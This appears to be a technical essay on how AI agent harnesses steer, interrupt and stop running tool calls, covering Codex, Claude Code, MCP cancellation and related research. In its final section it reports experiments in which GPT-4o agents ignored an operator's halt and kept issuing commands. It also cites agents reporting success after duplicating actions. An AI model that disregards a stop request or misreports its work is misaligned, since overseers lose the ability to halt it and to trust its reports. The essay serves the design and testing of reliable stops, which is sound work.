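In February 2026 OpenAI changed the Enter key so that pressing it while Codex is working submits a message immediately instead of queuing it, according to Ibrahim's *Make steer stable by default (#10690)*. In the spring 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, Enter adds new instructions to the current turn, which is a whole run, and Tab holds them for the next one.

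The model may not read a message as soon as it is submitted. According to OpenClaw, which can use Codex in place of its built-in runtime, Codex takes in waiting messages between model requests. OpenClaw adds no checks of its own between Codex's calls, so in the mailbox example the same "steer" setting would save Promotions with the built-in runtime but probably not with Codex. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user of the Codex app reported an even longer wait, with the steered message taking effect only after the current turn had finished.

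OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, also in a spring 2026 version, documents an interface through which other programs can control Codex. A steer request must specify its target turn, and it fails if that turn is no longer active. Programs previously steered Codex by sending the request that starts a turn. According to the change description, *feat(app-server): turn/steer API (#10821)*, a program might treat a turn as still active after the server had completed it, so its correction accidentally started a new turn.

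Other products accept that outcome. GitHub's toolkit moves a late steering message to the queue for the next turn, and OpenClaw's `/steer` command starts a normal run if none is active. This is convenient for additions but can be dangerous for revisions. Suppose the agent is deleting Promotions and the owner types "delete Spam instead". If the message arrives just after the run ends, the agent may delete both folders. With an error, the owner would at least know that the correction came too late.

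An interrupt request in Codex also specifies a turn. The server replies with an empty success message, but only the turn's later status, "interrupted", confirms that it has ended. OpenAI also provides a separate, experimental request that stops all background terminals in a conversation, so an interrupt alone may leave commands running there.

### Enter, Ctrl+Enter and Escape in Claude Code

If a person types a correction and presses Enter while Claude Code is running tool calls, the model receives it when those calls finish, before its next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* doesn't distinguish between calls that have started and calls that are waiting, but the wording suggests that all of them run first, as under OpenClaw's May rule. Shell commands entered with `!` and most of Claude Code's own commands wait until the turn ends.

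In Claude Code, Ctrl+Enter sends waiting messages immediately. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, if Claude Code is running a shell command or other work that can continue in the background, it moves the work there and lets the model read the messages. It interrupts the turn if the work can't be moved or if a shell command is waiting ahead of the messages.

OpenClaw's Send now therefore interrupts an ordinary shell command, while Claude Code's Ctrl+Enter keeps it running. If the command is a slow test, keeping it running saves work. If it is a loop that deletes files, the deletions continue while the model reads the message asking it to stop, and they end only when the command finishes or something else stops it. Before version 2.1.281, Ctrl+Enter interrupted the turn in both situations, so someone who learned the key then may expect it to stop the command. In some terminals, Ctrl+Enter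 registers as a plain Enter, which only queues the message.

Escape in Claude Code cancels the running call and interrupts the turn, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code then sends any queued messages right away. Suppose a developer queues "then delete the old branches" while the tests are running, notices that the tests are damaging a database, and presses Escape. The tests stop, and Claude Code sends the request to delete the branches. To prevent this, the developer has to take back the queued message with the Up key before pressing Escape, a step that is easy to forget in an emergency. OpenClaw's stop command cancels waiting messages before it aborts the run, so it fits the definition of a stop better than Escape, which is closer to a redirect when messages are waiting.

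### LangGraph's four options

LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, uses the term "double texting" for a second message sent before the first run has finished. LangChain's *Double texting* lists four options for handling this, which are available in LangSmith Deployment, the company's platform for running agents, but not in the open-source framework.

**Enqueue** is the default. The current run finishes, and new inputs then run in the order LangChain's server received them. A message about the receipts would wait for all four mailbox calls and for anything else the agent decided to do.

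**Reject** also lets the current run finish, but the new input fails with an error, as LangChain's *Reject concurrent* shows. It protects the mailbox no better than enqueue does, but the owner learns immediately that the message had no effect.

**Interrupt** halts the run, keeps the progress so far and continues with the new input. LangChain warns that a tool call may have started without finishing, and that the developer may have to handle or remove such calls. Removing one makes the conversation valid again but can hide what happened. If the archiving stopped after 250 newsletters and the developer's code deleted the call, the model would have no record that those newsletters had moved. It would be safer to give the call a result marking it as interrupted and possibly partly complete.

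**Rollback** halts the run and restores the agent's saved state to what it was before the run started. It can't bring back email deleted from an outside server, and it erases the record of the deletion. It also erases the message that started the run, so if the owner's new message is only "leave Promotions alone", the model no longer has the instruction to tidy the mailbox. Rollback suits a person who sends a complete new request, such as "tidy my mailbox but leave Promotions alone".

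## Stopping a tool call that is already running

Skipping queued calls doesn't stop the call that is already running. To stop it, the harness has to make another program stop, confirm that it has stopped, and tell the model accurately what happened. Joshi's November 2026 study of agent harnesses sets out requirements for all three steps and reports a stop that failed in Joshi's own harness.

### What a stop has to do

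Joshi describes each design decision on a "card" with options, requirements and a test. The stop card gives two ways to deliver a stop. A keystroke or an operating-system signal is simple but carries no reason. A structured request can go ahead of the queue and name who stopped the run, but the programs at both ends have to agree on a format. The harness can then look for a stop once per cycle, or before every tool start and every model request. These are options, and Joshi gives them no test status of their own. The requirements do have one:

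| After a stop | Status in Joshi's harness |
|---|---|
| No tool starts and no new request goes to the model | Tested |
| The harness withdraws every open approval question | Tested |
| Helper agents stop and report who stopped them | Tested |
| The model later receives only true information | Open |
| The program runs its closing tasks and exits with the correct code | Open |

"Tested" means that Crewroom, the desktop harness Joshi built, passed a test of the requirement. "Open" can mean unresolved or false, and Joshi found a case in which these two requirements were false.

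Joshi wrote the requirements, built the harness and scored it without a second rater, and has not published the harness or the tests. The three passes are therefore weak evidence about any other harness. The two failures are more credible, since developers have little reason to invent faults in their own product.

Stops are common enough to matter. One person's Crewroom logs show 40 runs that the person stopped and 320 that finished, or one stop for every eight completed runs.

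### Races between a stop and the next action

If the harness checks for a stop only once per cycle, queued calls can still start after the person presses the stop button. Under OpenClaw's May rule, queued calls could likewise start after a new message.

Checking before every call prevents this only if nothing slow happens between the check and the start. Before each tool call, many harnesses run a hook, which is a program the user has set up, for example to log the action. If the harness checks for a stop and then runs a five-second hook, it will miss a stop that arrives during those five seconds. The check should come last, and the harness should handle stops and tool starts one at a time. Each stop then either comes before a start and prevents it, or comes after the start and the harness has to abort the running call.

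An open approval question can also let an action run after a stop. Suppose the harness has asked whether it may delete Promotions, and the owner presses stop on a laptop while the question is still open on a phone. If the owner later taps Allow on the phone, the deletion could still run. Joshi therefore requires the harness to withdraw the question and refuse late answers.

Joshi lists two more ways a stop can fail. If a stop arrives while the harness is waiting to retry a failed model request, the harness may treat it as another failure. If a crash marker remains after a deliberate stop, a restart may resume the stopped work.

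### Recorded as aborted but still running

Joshi ran Crewroom in its one-shot mode, in which it takes one prompt, prints a result and exits. A simulated model service issued a tool call for a command that takes 30 seconds. Four seconds into the command, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end, including its side effect. The harness waited for it and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which conventionally means success. The same thing happened in all three trials.

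No new model request followed, so the stop did prevent further work. But anyone who read the record would have thought the command had ended early, and the agent would have reported an ordinary success to any script that launched it.

Killing the harness worked better. In three other trials, Joshi killed it four seconds into a 30-second command. The command also stopped each time, and when Joshi resumed the session, the model received a message that the outcome was unknown and that it should check.

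Joshi doesn't identify the cause of the false record, but a common one is cancelling the wait for a command instead of the command itself. Cloudflare's documentation for running commands in its cloud sandboxes warns that an abort signal cancels "only that wait or stream", and that a developer has to call a separate kill function to end the process. A harness that cancels only the wait regains control at once, so the abort can easily appear to have succeeded.

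The command may also have started other programs, which keep running if the harness ends only the first one. Joshi's card suggests killing the whole process group, a set of programs that the operating system can signal together. In 15 of 88 one-shot runs of Crewroom, programs started by tools were still running one second after the harness exited. Joshi didn't measure how long they survived.

### What the model needs to know afterwards

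The model can't see what happened to a call except through the result that the harness gives it. Suppose the mailbox owner asks the agent to forward 40 receipts to an accountant, and one command sends them one by one. The owner presses stop after 12 have gone, checks the address, and types "carry on". What happens next depends on the result the model received:

| Result given to the model | What it should mean | What the model should do if the owner resumes |
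|---|---|---|
| Did not run | The harness never started the call | Request it again |
| Did not finish | The call started and has definitely ended | Check what it did, then do the rest |
| Outcome unknown | The harness can't tell whether the call ran, finished or is still running | Check before repeating anything, perhaps more than once |

"Did not finish" is correct here if the command has ended. The model checks the Sent folder, finds 12 receipts and forwards the other 28. If the harness reports "did not run", the model forwards all 40, and the accountant gets 12 of them twice. If the harness reports "did not finish" while the command is still running, as in Joshi's trials, the model finds 12 in the Sent folder and forwards the other 28. The old command also forwards those 28, so the accountant gets them twice.

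A wrong result can also make the model give up. Joshi warns against reporting a call as "denied, do not retry" when a stop closed its approval question. The owner hadn't refused anything, but the model may then avoid forwarding receipts for the rest of the conversation. Joshi recommends reporting that the call did not run and that nobody refused it.

Crewroom doesn't fully separate these cases. Joshi's list of the ways a call can end puts calls stopped before they started in the same category as calls aborted midway. The model gets the same sentence for both, and the person sees "Didn't run", so the owner could see that message for a command that had already sent 12 emails. After a crash, Crewroom makes the opposite mistake and reports calls that never started as "outcome unknown". This error is safer because it leads only to an unnecessary check.

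OpenAI's Codex originally did not tell the model when it had been stopped. Graika, jif-oai and Traut report in *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns* that the model could not tell that its previous work had been aborted and might repeat it, for example by reopening pull requests (proposals to merge code). Their change adds a hidden message to the conversation after an interruption, telling the model not to continue the old work unless the user asks and warning that aborted commands "may have partially executed; verify current state before retrying". The message survives when Codex summarises a long conversation, unlike the instruction that Summer Yue's agent lost.

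Graika and colleagues say their test ensures that later turns don't repeat side effects. The test interrupts a 60-second command, sends a follow-up and confirms that the next model request includes the hidden warning. But it uses a simulated model service, so it shows that Codex sends the warning but not that a model follows it.

The messages that describe an interrupt to the model have to change when the harness does. Codex used to end background terminals when a user interrupted a run. According to the change notes in *Agent IDE*, a project derived from Codex, a later version keeps them running. The old message to the model stated that these processes had been terminated. This would have become false, so the developers changed the message to warn that they may still be running.

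### When checking isn't enough

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that agents produced significantly fewer duplicates when the software around them checked the real state before retrying an ambiguous failure. This works if the effects of the first attempt are already visible. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested the case where they are not yet visible.

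Li gave agents tasks in six simulated services, such as billing and email, and made some requests time out. In some cases the request had gone through and only the reply was lost. Leading models that were told to do everything exactly once nearly always checked whether the request had gone through before deciding whether to retry, and duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of these episodes. In other cases the request was still on its way and took effect later. The same models checked, found nothing and tried again, duplicating the action in 56 per cent of episodes. Across the study, agents reported success in 90 per cent of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

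Better reasoning can't help an agent determine whether a request was lost or only delayed. Suppose the agent keeps checking whether the request has taken effect and, if it finds nothing, repeats the action within ten minutes. Until the original request takes effect, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. If the original takes eleven minutes, the agent will already have repeated the action. Li proves that this can happen with any waiting time, so waiting is safe only if someone knows the longest possible delay.

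Li studied timeouts rather than stops, but the model is in the same position after a false "aborted". For a local command, the harness can avoid this by confirming that the process has ended before it reports a result. It may be unable to confirm this for work on a remote server, which can ignore a cancellation.

Li's most effective remedy was an idempotency key, a unique code that a client attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if it arrives several times. When Li let every action that changes something accept a key, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. The remedy works only if the service supports keys, and Li's simulated email service didn't until Li added them for this comparison.

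If the harness can detect that a call is still running, it should report that instead of "outcome unknown". *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a harness that does this for slow tools. If a call takes too long, the harness gives the model a job number and an interim result showing that the work is still under way, then adds the final result to the conversation later. After a stop, a harness could do the same for a command it failed to end.

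The exact wording of a message can also affect what a model does. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid idempotency key to reuse after a timeout, along with an extra key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two other models in the GPT-5.6 family made the right choice every time. Harness developers should therefore test messages such as "did not finish" on every model the harness supports.

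### Sema Code's four phases

Sema Code, an open framework for building coding agents into other software, divides a stop into four cases according to when it arrives. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sema Code*, describe them in general terms, but they are easy to apply to the mailbox:

1. The model has requested four calls and none has started. Sema Code gives each one a placeholder result marking it as cancelled.
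2. The archiving is about to start. Sema Code skips it and returns a cancellation.
3. The archiving is running. Sema Code distinguishes a refusal by the user, which it keeps permanently in the conversation, from an ordinary abort.
4. All the calls have ended, but the next model request hasn't gone out. Sema Code clears any unfinished results and ends the run.

In the first two cases, the harness can truthfully report "did not run". Crewroom failed in the third case, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether Sema Code confirms that the process has ended. They tested the framework by using it in two products and didn't measure how well individual mechanisms work, so there is no evidence of how reliably it stops.

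Sema Code's helper agents keep separate conversations but share one abort control with the main agent, so a single stop reaches all of them. Helpers can't start other helpers, which makes it easier to be sure that none has been missed. Joshi notes that a command started by a helper may keep running after the stop.

If a person stops only one helper, the harness also needs a rule for what to tell the main agent. Joshi would have the helper report who stopped it. Codex doesn't notify the main agent because, as jif-oai (2026) explains in *feat: make interrupt state not final for multi-agents*, the main agent might immediately tell the helper to start again. Sending no notification prevents that, but a main agent that is waiting for the helper keeps waiting. A message such as "the user stopped this helper; don't restart it unless asked" would end the wait, but it would prevent a restart only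 if the model complied.

### Cancelled calls in Agentao

Agentao, a harness for agents that work on a user's own computer, gives every cancelled call an explicit result and a final entry in its event log. This is meant to prevent logs that show a call starting but never ending (Jin, Jiao and Tong, *AGENTAO*, 2026). A complete log helps anyone who later has to work out what the agent did.

However, Agentao can cancel only tools that support cancellation. If a tool doesn't, and the harness still writes a final entry so that the log looks complete, that entry could be as false as Crewroom's "aborted before completion". Jin and colleagues don't discuss this case and acknowledge that they haven't evaluated Agentao quantitatively.

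Agentao's results for denied and cancelled calls also include an instruction not to retry the denied action by other means. This makes sense after a refusal, because the model might otherwise try to get the same result another way. After a stop, the instruction is close to the "denied, do not retry" message that Joshi warns against. The owner who stopped the forwarding to check an address would then have to persuade the agent that forwarding was allowed.

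### Testing a stop at each phase

Joshi tests stops with a simulated model service that returns prepared replies and can hold a reply back. The tester can then press stop at a chosen moment:

| When the stop arrives | A fault to look for |
|---|---|
| Before a model request goes out | The harness sends it anyway |
| While the model is writing its reply | A call from the unfinished reply runs |
| While an approval question is open | A late "Allow" runs the action |
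| During a slow hook | The tool starts when the hook ends |
| While a tool is running | The process survives the stop |
| During a wait before a retry | The harness treats the stop as a failure and tries again |

After each stop, the test checks that no tool or model request has started since, that no process is still alive, that the model received the right kind of result, and that the program ran its closing tasks and exited with the right code. It orders events by sequence number because an event before the stop could have the same timestamp as the stop and be counted as coming after it.

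Checking the side effect directly is also worthwhile, because a test that read only Crewroom's record would have passed. If the 30-second command creates a file at the end, the tester can wait a full minute and confirm that the file doesn't exist.

Joshi repeats the approval and hook tests thirty times to catch races. Thirty repeats will miss a fault that occurs in one run in ten about 4 per cent of the time, but they will miss one that occurs in one run in a hundred about 74 per cent of the time. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause. Forcing the order of events is more reliable than repetition. For example, a test can keep the hook from finishing until the harness has received the stop.

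A test can also pass because it cannot fail. Joshi checks for this by planting small mistakes in a copy of the program and seeing whether the tests fail. To check a stop test this way, the developer could delete the check that runs before each tool starts and confirm that the hook test fails.

Finally, the tests have to cover every way of running the harness. Crewroom had passed scripted tests of its result messages, exit codes and closing tasks before the Ctrl-C trials showed failures in one-shot mode. Codex's one-shot mode had a different fault and could keep running after Ctrl-C. Rygaard's *Handle exec shutdown on Interrupt* fixed this by making an interrupted run shut the program down. Scripts often start one-shot runs, so there may be nobody watching to notice that the agent hasn't stopped.

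## Cancelling work on tool servers and model servers

A harness can kill a command on its own computer and check that the process has ended, though some harnesses do neither. When the work runs on another organisation's server, the harness can only request cancellation and rely on the server to act. This applies to tool servers, which carry out actions such as deleting email, and to model servers, which generate the model's replies.

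### How MCP cancels a call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. The harness acts as a client and sends requests to tool servers, each with its own ID. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the current revision of 28 July 2026, gives a client two ways to cancel a request, depending on the connection:

- If the server runs on the same computer and communicates through its standard input and output, the client sends a short message with the request's ID and, if it likes, a reason.
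- If the client reaches the server over HTTP, the protocol of the web, it closes the stream on which it was waiting for the response. The server must treat this as a cancellation.

A server that receives a cancellation should stop the work, free the resources and send no response. In such standards, "should" means a recommendation, not a requirement. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. The last exception is broad, because it covers any tool whose developer never wrote a way to stop it.

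Each cancellation applies to one request, so a late one can't hit the next call by mistake, as it can in PostgreSQL. Over HTTP, however, when the stream closes, the server can't tell whether the connection was lost or a person pressed stop. According to the list of changes from the Model Context Protocol (2026), since the July revision a client can't reconnect to a broken stream and has to send the work again as a new request with a new ID. If a tool had already forwarded 12 receipts when the connection failed, the new request could forward them again, unless the tool can recognise the repeat some other way, such as by an idempotency key.

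### When the cancel and the result cross

Suppose the mailbox agent uses a mail server's MCP tools over HTTP, and request 123 is to delete everything in the Promotions folder:

1. The server deletes the last of 214 emails and sends the result, "214 deleted".
2. Before the result arrives, the owner presses stop. The harness closes the stream for request 123.
3. The result reaches a stream that the harness has already closed, so the harness never reads it.
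4. The server detects the closed stream, but it has finished request 123 and has nothing left to cancel.

Both sides have followed the standard, but the harness has lost the only report that the emails are gone. If the cancellation had arrived after 90 deletions, a well-behaved server would have stopped there and also sent nothing. The harness can't tell these cases apart, so it should tell the model "outcome unknown" and then check the folder before telling the owner anything about the receipts.

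With a local server, the result would still arrive after the harness had sent the cancellation. MCP recommends that the client ignore this late response, which is sensible if "ignore" means the result mustn't restart the run. But the harness would do well to keep the result for its record and its acknowledgement, since it is the best available evidence of what happened.

MCP also recommends that applications show when someone has requested a cancellation. The protocol gives them no basis for showing more than that, because an ordinary cancellation gets no reply.

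### Long-running tasks

Some tool calls take minutes or hours, which is too long to hold a connection open. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* introduces an optional extension for these calls. The server answers the call with a task ID, and the client periodically asks for the task's status. A task survives a lost connection, so closing the stream no longer stops the work. To stop it, the client has to send a separate `tasks/cancel` request with the task's ID.

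The server must acknowledge this request, but the acknowledgement confirms only that the request arrived, and the server doesn't have to stop the task. Under the full specification, also titled *Tasks*, the status may remain "working" after the acknowledgement and may end as "completed". An earlier version included the task's status in the reply to a cancel request. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) removed it because a separate program often decides later whether and when to stop, so the reply would usually just repeat what the next status check would show.

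A client is allowed to delete its record of a task as soon as it has sent the cancel request. A harness with a stop button should keep the task ID, because it needs the ID to find out how the task ended. Even a "cancelled" status doesn't show how much the server had already done, such as how many emails it had deleted, although the server can add a message with such details.

| Kind of call | How the harness cancels it | What the server must do | How the harness learns the outcome |
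|---|---|---|---|
| Local server | Sends a message with the request's ID | Nothing, though it should stop and send no response | From a late result, if one arrives, or by checking |
| Server over HTTP | Closes the response stream | Treat this as a cancellation and send nothing more | By checking separately |
| Long-running task | Sends `tasks/cancel` with the task's ID | Acknowledge the request | By asking for the task's status |

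The server chooses which calls become tasks, so a harness that supports tasks has to handle both tasks and ordinary calls. The server has to create a task before it sends the task's ID, so the owner may press stop while the ID is on its way. The harness then closes the stream and never receives the ID. The server should treat the closed stream as a cancellation. If it leaves the task running instead, the harness can't cancel it, because it doesn't have the ID and the current version of the extension has no method for listing tasks.

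### Whether the tool checks

A cancellation that reaches the server still has to reach the code doing the work. The Model Context Protocol's C# toolkit passes each tool a cancellation signal, which the tool has to check, much as a Java thread checks a shared variable.

*Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices, measured the effect of checking for cancellation before each write. Its test job had twelve stages, each of which waited 200 milliseconds and then wrote a record. The experiment cancelled the job after three records. In the half of the 24 runs that included the check, the job always stopped after stage three. In the other half, it always finished all twelve stages, writing eight or nine of the records after the system had already answered the cancel request.

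If each stage had deleted a folder, the owner would have received a reply to the stop request and then lost eight or nine more folders. The checks worked perfectly here, but the stages were short and the job reached a check every fifth of a second. A tool that spends ten minutes inside one operation can't check until the operation ends. The experiment also didn't measure how much the checks slow down a job that nobody cancels.

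Cancellations also fail in practice on their way to the tool. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes a category for cancellations that never pass through the session or that the running code ignores. These faults can leave a call without a clear ending.

### Separating authority from resources

Model servers differ because a redirect often makes only part of their work useless. Suppose the model is reading a long conversation about the mailbox when the owner types "leave Promotions alone". The harness adds this message to the conversation and requests a new reply. The old reply is obsolete, but the server's work on the unchanged part of the conversation is still useful.

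A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores intermediate results for the tokens it has processed in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Today's servers usually handle a change of plan by aborting the old request and accepting a new one. But tokens from the old reply may already be waiting for delivery, and the graphics processors may still be generating more. Other requests may also push the part of the cache that the new request could reuse out of memory before it arrives.

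*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes RETIRE, an NVIDIA system built into vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers. RETIRE treats the change as a single handover. A request holds resources such as memory and processor time, while a numbered version holds authority, meaning permission to publish output or pass on state. A version can lose its authority before its request has released its resources.

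The mailbox change would work as follows, if the old plan is version 7 and the new one is version 8:

1. **Advance.** The server makes version 8 current. It checks the version again whenever it delivers output, so it discards any version 7 tokens that are still waiting. These might include the end of a tool call to delete Promotions, which the harness then never receives in full.
2. **Fence.** The server starts no more work for version 7. Work already on the GPUs continues to the next safe point, and each part of the system confirms that it has stopped writing to the shared cache.
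3. **Align.** The server compares the two conversations and finds the longest opening stretch they share. It checks that version 7 finished processing this stretch, that the model's settings match and that the cached data belongs to the right customer.
4. **Resume.** Version 8 takes over the checked part of the cache and processes only the rest of the conversation. If a check fails, it starts from nothing.
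5. **Reclaim.** The server frees version 7's remaining memory in the background, while version 8 is already running.

The checks before the handover matter because leftover state can affect later behaviour. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that cached state from an aborted branch changed a later decision in 25 of 63 test cases, even though the application had removed the branch from the conversation. Rebuilding the cache removed the effect.

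The same model covers pause and stop requests. A pause leaves the current version's authority in place, and a stop ends that authority without transferring it to another version.

### What RETIRE gained

With the ordinary abort in vLLM, applications received 170 obsolete tokens after the change of plan across 18 trials, but with RETIRE they received none. This result matters most for safety because an obsolete token may belong to a tool call.

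RETIRE can also save time. An ordinary abort followed by a fresh start takes

*time for the old work to end + time to process the whole new conversation*,

whereas RETIRE takes

*time to reach a safe point + time to check the cache + time to process the changed part*.

Zhang and colleagues measured the two savings separately and together. They used a conversation of 8,192 tokens, of which the old and new versions shared 90 per cent, and made the change 1.1 seconds into processing:

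| Method | Median time to the first new token | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Abort, then start from nothing | 1,127 ms | None |
| Stop the old work sooner | 1,068 ms | 5.6% |
| Reuse the finished part | 1,011 ms | 10.3% |
| Both | 951 ms | 17.1% |

The percentages are medians of paired comparisons, so they don't exactly match the medians beside them.

The baseline in this test is weak, because vLLM can already reuse cached text without RETIRE. When vLLM's ordinary cache still held everything, RETIRE was 1 to 2 per cent slower. RETIRE did better when other requests had filled the memory in the meantime. On one type of GPU, the new reply then began up to 6.87 times sooner measured from the end of the competing work, but at most 1.19 times sooner measured from the interruption. The time saved on a single redirect is therefore modest and depends on how busy the server is.

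The gain was much larger when changes came in bursts. Zhang and colleagues took the timing of real interruptions from a month of coding-agent logs and replayed the busiest two minutes, in which users or programs changed three tasks 24 times. They replaced the real conversations with a standard test prompt. Over three replays there were nine final versions, the ones that were still wanted at the end:

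| | Ordinary abort | RETIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete tokens delivered (median) | 40,499 | 0 |
| Final versions that produced output | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Median wait for the first token, where there was one | 87 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Useful tokens per second (median) | 9.77 | 54.0 |

With ordinary aborts, up to 22 obsolete tasks ran at once and competed with the work people still wanted. A user who sends several corrections in quick succession could therefore wait longest for the result of the latest one.

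Zhang and colleagues tested their own system, and many of their comparisons are based on three to five pairs of runs. When nobody interrupted, the system took about 1 per cent longer to generate text.

### Effects that have already left the server

RETIRE can't recall output that it delivered before the change. If the harness received version 7's complete call to delete Promotions one second before the owner's message and passed the call to the mail server, RETIRE will discard any later output from version 7, but the deletion will continue. Zhang and colleagues leave such external actions to the agent's own software, which has to cancel the call through MCP and then find out what the call did.

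A harness could label each call in its own queue with the version number of the plan that produced it, then check that the number is still current immediately before starting the call. Once the owner's message had led to a new plan, the harness would not start any calls queued under the old one.

The results of old tool calls need different treatment from old text. A model server can discard an obsolete reply that nobody has received, because the reply hasn't changed anything outside the server. But the message "214 deleted" describes a change that has already happened, and it remains true even when the plan that caused it is no longer in force. The harness should refuse new actions from an old version of the plan but keep accepting reports about its earlier ones.

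### Rapid Reset and the price of a free cancel

HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, lets a browser send many requests over one connection and cancel any of them individually, for example when someone scrolls past a picture before it has loaded. The server limits how many requests a client may have open at once, often to 100. A cancelled request stops counting towards the limit immediately, even if the server is still cleaning up after it.

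In August 2023, attackers exploited this gap by sending and cancelling requests in enormous numbers. The limit never took effect, because each cancel immediately freed the client's allowance while the server still had work to do for the cancelled request. Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023) reports a peak of 201 million requests per second from only about 20,000 machines. *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date* (Kiner and April, 2023) reports a peak at Google above 398 million, seven and a half times the largest attack of the year before. Servers that passed requests on to other machines were especially exposed, because the machine that received the cancel was not the one doing the work. Agent harnesses and tool servers are often set up the same way.

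Cloudflare began counting the cancellations on each connection and closing connections where clients abused them. It also changed its queues so that cancelled work ended sooner, and temporarily barred the attacking addresses from HTTP/2. eSecurity Planet's *‘Rapid Reset’ DDoS Attack Hits HTTP/2 Web Servers* reports that the web server NGINX instead limited how many new requests a client could start within one cycle of the server's work, whether or not the client had cancelled the earlier ones.

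One of Cloudflare's first measures hurt ordinary users. It lowered the limit on open requests to 64, without knowing that many browsers default to a limit of 100. Some pages, such as image galleries, caused browsers to send 100 requests at once. Cloudflare's servers rejected 36 of them, counted the rejections as misbehaviour and closed the connection, so the whole page failed to load. When Cloudflare realised this, it set the limit to 100.

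The later defences worked better. In 2025, researchers at Tel Aviv University disclosed a related weakness, in which a client makes the server cancel requests itself. Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *MadeYouReset* that the measures from 2023 already gave most major HTTP/2 software substantial protection against it.

A harness should still never refuse a person's stop because there have been too many. Limiting new work is safer. A tool server could count a cancelled call against the client's allowance until the work has actually ended. If an agent may run four calls at once and cancels four slow ones, it then can't start four more until the old ones end. This never delays a stop, because a stop starts no new work, but it can delay a redirect, which does. RETIRE is riskier because it starts the successor before freeing the old memory. In the replay, however, its cleanup took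 about a millisecond, and it can limit how much old state it keeps for each customer.

Well-meaning clients can cause a similar overload. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, sent a vLLM server requests at 2.7 times its capacity for 107 seconds, then cut the rate to 0.6 times capacity. Their clients cancelled any request that took longer than two minutes and retried it up to three times. On three models, the server answered only 13 to 38 per cent of the requests that arrived in the twelve minutes after the burst. Without retries, it recovered every time. In traces from one model, 79 to 85 per cent of vLLM's work on prompts went to requests it later aborted, partly because steps already on the GPU couldn't be stopped.

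Strictly limiting retries restored service but left about half of the burst's requests unanswered on that model. Connecting each retry to the work already under way answered all the requests, some of them late. This failed when the server obeyed each cancel immediately, because no work remained to connect to. Connecting retries worked again when the server waited ten seconds before cancelling, though in those runs a retry always arrived in time, so the server never cancelled anything.

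A ten-second delay is reasonable after a timeout, when the client probably still wants the answer. It would be a serious fault after a person presses stop, particularly if a tool server is deleting email. The server therefore needs a way to distinguish a timeout from a stop. Zhang and Wang cite one software toolkit that recommends a separate cancel request for a user's stop, so that a dropped connection doesn't end the work. MCP over HTTP doesn't distinguish the two for ordinary calls, because the client closes the stream in both cases.

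## Experiments on whether models obey a stop

When a harness only passes a stop request to the model as text, compliance in experiments ranges from zero to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the model, its instructions about stop requests and where the text appears.

### A halt in the middle of a server check

The June 2026 study *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, by Thamilvendhan Munirathinam, used a harmless task in which an agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. The agent could only read and typically needed four commands. After the first or second command, the harness delivered a halt, with an operator's request as the stated reason and an instruction for any AI agent to "issue no further commands" and return control to its operator.

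Munirathinam ran 40 trials with a halt on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The halt came at the end of a command's output in half the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half. The agent never stopped, and it ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the halt. This is the expected average if the halt had no effect, because a four-command check has three commands left after the first and two after the second.

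The position of the text did affect whether the agent mentioned the halt. The agent mentioned the halt in its final report every time it came as a message, and never when it came in tool output. In the message cases, the agent had usually finished all the checks before it mentioned the halt, and it sometimes apologized.

Munirathinam then repeated the tool-output version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which usually stopped:

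| Model and place of the halt | Trials | Mentioned the halt | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, tool output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, message | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini again, tool output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tool output | 20 | 19 | 16 |

Gemini completed the check in all ten trials without a halt, so it wasn't simply finishing early.

A stop sent as text can therefore fail in three ways. It may not reach the model in time, as probably happened to Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw. It may reach the model but have no visible effect, like the halts in tool output. Or the model may detect it and continue anyway. Delivering the message sooner fixes only the first problem, and placing it more prominently helps only with the second.

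The remaining commands in this task were few and harmless, so Munirathinam acknowledges that the agents may have been "wrapping up" rather than ignoring the halt. The study still counts this as disobedience because, under its rules, unfinished work is no reason to continue after a halt. Agents might be more careful if the remaining commands deleted email, but the experiment didn't test that.

Munirathinam also tested a notice at login that asked AI agents to leave. GPT-4o-mini left in 20 of 20 trials and GPT-4o in 15 of 20. Munirathinam concludes that such requests work less well once an agent has started its task. That is true of the OpenAI models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash complied more often during the task (16 of 20 trials) than at login (11 of 20). The Gemini difference could be chance with so few trials, but it doesn't support a general rule.

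### Newer models

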